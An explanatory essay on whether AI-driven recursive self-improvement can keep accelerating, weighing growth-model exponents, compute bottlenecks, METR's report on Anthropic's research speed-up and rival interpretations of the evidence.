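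Now suppose AI systems supply the effort, using a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ is proportional to $A$ and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and longer if $\lambda$ is smaller.

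In the table, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the unit of time is the length of the first doubling.

| Who supplies the effort | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for the first ten doublings | Time for the next ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with $\lambda = 0.6$ | 0.93 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| AI, with $\lambda = 0.4$ | 1.07 | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| A fixed number of people | 1.41 | 75 | 2,400 |

With $\lambda = 0.6$, all the doublings together take $1/(1-2^{-0.1}) \approx 15$ times as long as the first. If the first took four months, $A$ would become infinite after about five years. No real quantity can become infinite, so the model must fail at some point, but $A$ could grow enormously before it does.

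The two AI cases differ less at the start than later. Ten doublings, which multiply $A$ by about a thousand, take 7.5 units of time in one case and 13.9 in the other, so we could not tell from a few years of rapid progress which case applied.

Past growth offers some evidence about the exponents. If research effort grows at a steady rate $g_R$, the growth rate of $A$, $g_A$, settles where $g_A/g_R = \lambda/\beta$. This ratio has to exceed 1 for self-improvement to speed up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. But the estimates they list for leading models range from a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency for the initial stage of training to a tenfold yearly gain for the whole process. If effort triples each year, the ratio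 could be anywhere from 0.83 to 2.1.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

AI researchers also need compute to run experiments, and better software doesn't give them more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add compute to the standard model as a second input. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily researchers' work can replace compute.

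If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute, and the threshold is still $\lambda > \beta$. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort. For example, with an elasticity of one half and equal weights on the two inputs, giving a balanced laboratory unlimited researchers only doubles its effective effort. Self-improvement would then keep speeding up only if ideas became easier to find as the software advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

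At an elasticity of exactly 1, the condition for acceleration is $(1-\gamma)\lambda > \beta$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of compute in research. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma$ must be below one sixth. Even a moderate need for compute could therefore stop a process that would otherwise accelerate.

Both sides have plausible arguments. More researchers could design experiments more carefully, or learn from small experiments what would otherwise take a large one. But someone eventually has to test an idea at full scale, and that takes resources however much thought goes into it.

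Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, so they could examine how far the companies shifted from people to compute. Their estimate was 2.58, which means researchers can easily replace compute.

They then counted experiments close in size to the company's largest models, instead of raw compute. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even as chips got cheaper. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

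The data are too limited to show which estimate is better. They contain only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of the compute used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 percent of its research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the elasticity if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both of Whitfill and Wu's results could be wrong.

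### How strong the feedback is

The standard model assumes that doubling $A$ doubles the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure this step using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Judging from past models, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises the score by about 4.5 points. If $\lambda/\beta$ is 1, progress speeds up only if those 4.5 points more than double the research effort, so each point must increase it by more than roughly 15 percent.

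Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms would raise research effort by only about 48 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

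The staff's estimate is probably too high, so the feedback may have been even weaker. But an average over this period could hide a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

They also describe how progress could speed up for a while and then slow down. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, training would be only twice as efficient. AlphaEvolve ran into a similar limit, because the code it sped up took up so little of Gemini's training time. Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to show their full benefit, in which case a laboratory that stopped adding compute would eventually stall.

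Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the standard model wrongly treats many weak researchers as a substitute for a single excellent one. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI can do per unit of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

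In this model, AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. Improving capability alone lets AI do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to be shared across all of them.

| | Estimated return | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

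Both returns must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. That happened in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency improved. None of the simulations accelerated indefinitely in the fifth where efficiency improved most slowly, compared with 85 percent in the fifth where it improved fastest. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

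The 49 percent figure is more useful as a guide to what to measure next than as a forecast, because the model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out the compute for experiments and training. If Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is right, the true chance is smaller.

### What AI companies report

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that in August Claude had "led" 26 percent of its research and development on AI models, up from under 1 percent in February. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Claude leads a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction, with people supervising. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so they may have overestimated what Claude could do, but a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise.

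The index doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If 26 percent refers to working time, and Claude did that part instantly while the rest took as long as before, the research would go only $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead.

Anthropic's estimates of the overall speed-up have risen quickly. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. It was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

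Around the start of November, Anthropic updated the filing for its planned public share sale. According to Hyperdimensional, the company disclosed in the filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A company about to sell shares has a reason to present its technology as advancing quickly, but it also has legal reasons not to mislead investors.

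OpenAI has published less that is relevant to the threshold. It announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks. In November, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quoted the company as "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Neither statement includes a measurement of how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

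### METR's investigation

The best outside evidence comes from a report that METR published on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

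The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR could include models that Anthropic had not released.

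METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

These figures are closer to Anthropic's August estimate than they first appear. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without this extra help would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast ($2/1.2$), which is still less than double. This comparison is rough because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period. However, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR also reviewed the August risk report and non-public data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

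Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, people using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain isn't the whole company's. If the poll were accurate and the pace had only doubled, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.28 in the standard model, meaning that extra effort helps surprisingly little. The staff more likely overestimated their gains.

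A survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May also suggests caution. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. People may spend some of the time they save on less valuable tasks.

Counting code avoids relying on what people remember, but it has other problems. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. His argument depends on lines of code being as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

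### What the redactions conceal

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about data they can't see. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about some of it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. This concern is reasonable if the details would speed up other companies. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the 80 percent figure, the report's most important figure for recursive self-improvement.

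The redactions also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Salvaggio is more sceptical of the exercise and describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic. METR does not accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR depended on Anthropic for the data, but a finding that Anthropic had understated its own acceleration doesn't seem to favour the company.

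### AI or more compute

In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, who works at Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, offers a rival explanation for the acceleration. He points out that METR ruled out only training compute as the cause. Anthropic's AI systems also need inference compute, which runs models after training, to write code, design experiments and generate data. Every leading laboratory has expanded its inference compute enormously.

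The effect could be large. If $\lambda = 0.5$, a laboratory that quadrupled its research effort would double its pace, even if its models had not improved. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share presumably started very small, so total effort need not have grown 100-fold. Such rapid growth can't continue for long.

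Still, the two explanations overlap, because a laboratory wouldn't spend much on running coding agents if they were useless. Better models are therefore part of the reason for the extra inference compute. AI's contribution depends on how good the models are and how many copies the laboratory runs. METR's 80 percent figure doesn't separate model quality from the number of copies, and only model quality would continue to grow if the stock of chips were fixed.

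One could also count the extra compute as part of the loop. Better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips, which help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in one version of their model and expect it to be slower than feedback through software. The self-improving system is then a company with customers and suppliers, which is quite different from a program that needs no outside help.

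A change in method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline already includes early reasoning models, so their arrival alone can't explain the doubling since October 2025. But a later improvement in how companies train them could explain part of it.

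### Who chooses the tasks

Ball accepts that METR found good evidence of weak recursion, which he thinks is normal for a technology. Smiths used iron tools to make more and better iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, AI would develop its successor autonomously. Ball sees almost no evidence of this because he suspects people still specify many of the tasks.

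METR's own findings partly support him. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assists human research and doesn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. They also described early signs that this could change soon.

But the distinction between weak and strong recursion concerns who is in control, and it doesn't determine whether progress will keep accelerating. In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates all research. Under his assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour could raise research output to at most about 6 times what people produce alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90 percent. Progress could therefore become extremely fast while people still specified the most important tasks. A fully autonomous system could also slow down if ideas became hard to find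 too quickly.

Salvaggio doubts that gains on checkable tasks carry over to other research. He compares a closed system of AI agents to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, because copies of one model tend to choose similar tasks and repeat one another's ideas. He cites an experiment by Kirgis and others in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished conference papers, and the people who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering well but did not respond properly to feedback or recognise when an approach had failed.

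This is a harder test than most benchmarks, but it covered only two papers, and the agents worked without the human direction that Anthropic's models receive. It is good evidence against the claim that AI could already run a research programme alone, but weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research that people direct.

Some evidence also suggests that well-specified tests overstate practical progress. In a short research note from March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If models improve faster at passing tests than at writing code people want, Anthropic's index will exaggerate the acceleration. METR acknowledged this possibility, and also that progress in its baseline period may have been unusually slow.

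### The case for alarm

Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's index and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Salvaggio quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months.

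These forecasts assume that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI already leads. It seems more likely to be harder, since laboratories have good reason to automate the easiest tasks first. But forecasters have also been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

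A better argument for alarm holds even below the threshold. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, people have half as long to find out what each model can do and to correct its faults. In the standard model with $\lambda = 0.4$, self-improvement slows from the start, but each doubling takes only 7 percent longer than the last. If the first took four months, software would still become about a thousand times better in under five years. Ball agrees that weak recursion could bring faster progress in the coming year than anyone has seen, with serious risks in areas such as biology and cryptography. He supports embedded evaluators and independent audits but opposes banning the use of AI to improve AI, partly because safety research also depends on it.

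Finding out whether the loop could sustain itself would require separating the benefit of better models from the benefit of running more of them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. If some teams used the newest model and others its predecessor, with the same budget for inference compute, the difference in their progress would show whether each point on the index was worth 9 percent, 15 percent or more. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and inference, which no leading laboratory has done in detail.
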